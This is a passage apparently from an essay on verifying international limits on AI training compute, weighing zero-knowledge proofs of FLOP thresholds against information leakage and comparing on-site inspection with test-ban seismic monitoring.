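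If the tools work, monitors could gain certainty without asking for more records, which would greatly weaken Daley's loop. An inspector who learns only that a run stayed below 10^26 FLOP learns little about how the developer trained the model, but a long series of such answers could reveal the pattern of a laboratory's work. Daley accepts that a zero-knowledge protocol can limit what each answer gives away, and mentions research that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks. Neither the protocol nor the research shows that a whole monitoring system would withstand a hostile state.

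The test-ban talks give the engineers some support, because better seismology seems to have brought the two sides' numbers for on-site inspections closer together. But seismometers worked from a distance, without exposing whatever else a state was doing near the site, whereas most instruments for checking compute have to sit inside the data centre. Searching for undeclared chips could still require visits to other sites, and each side would again have to say how many visits it would allow.
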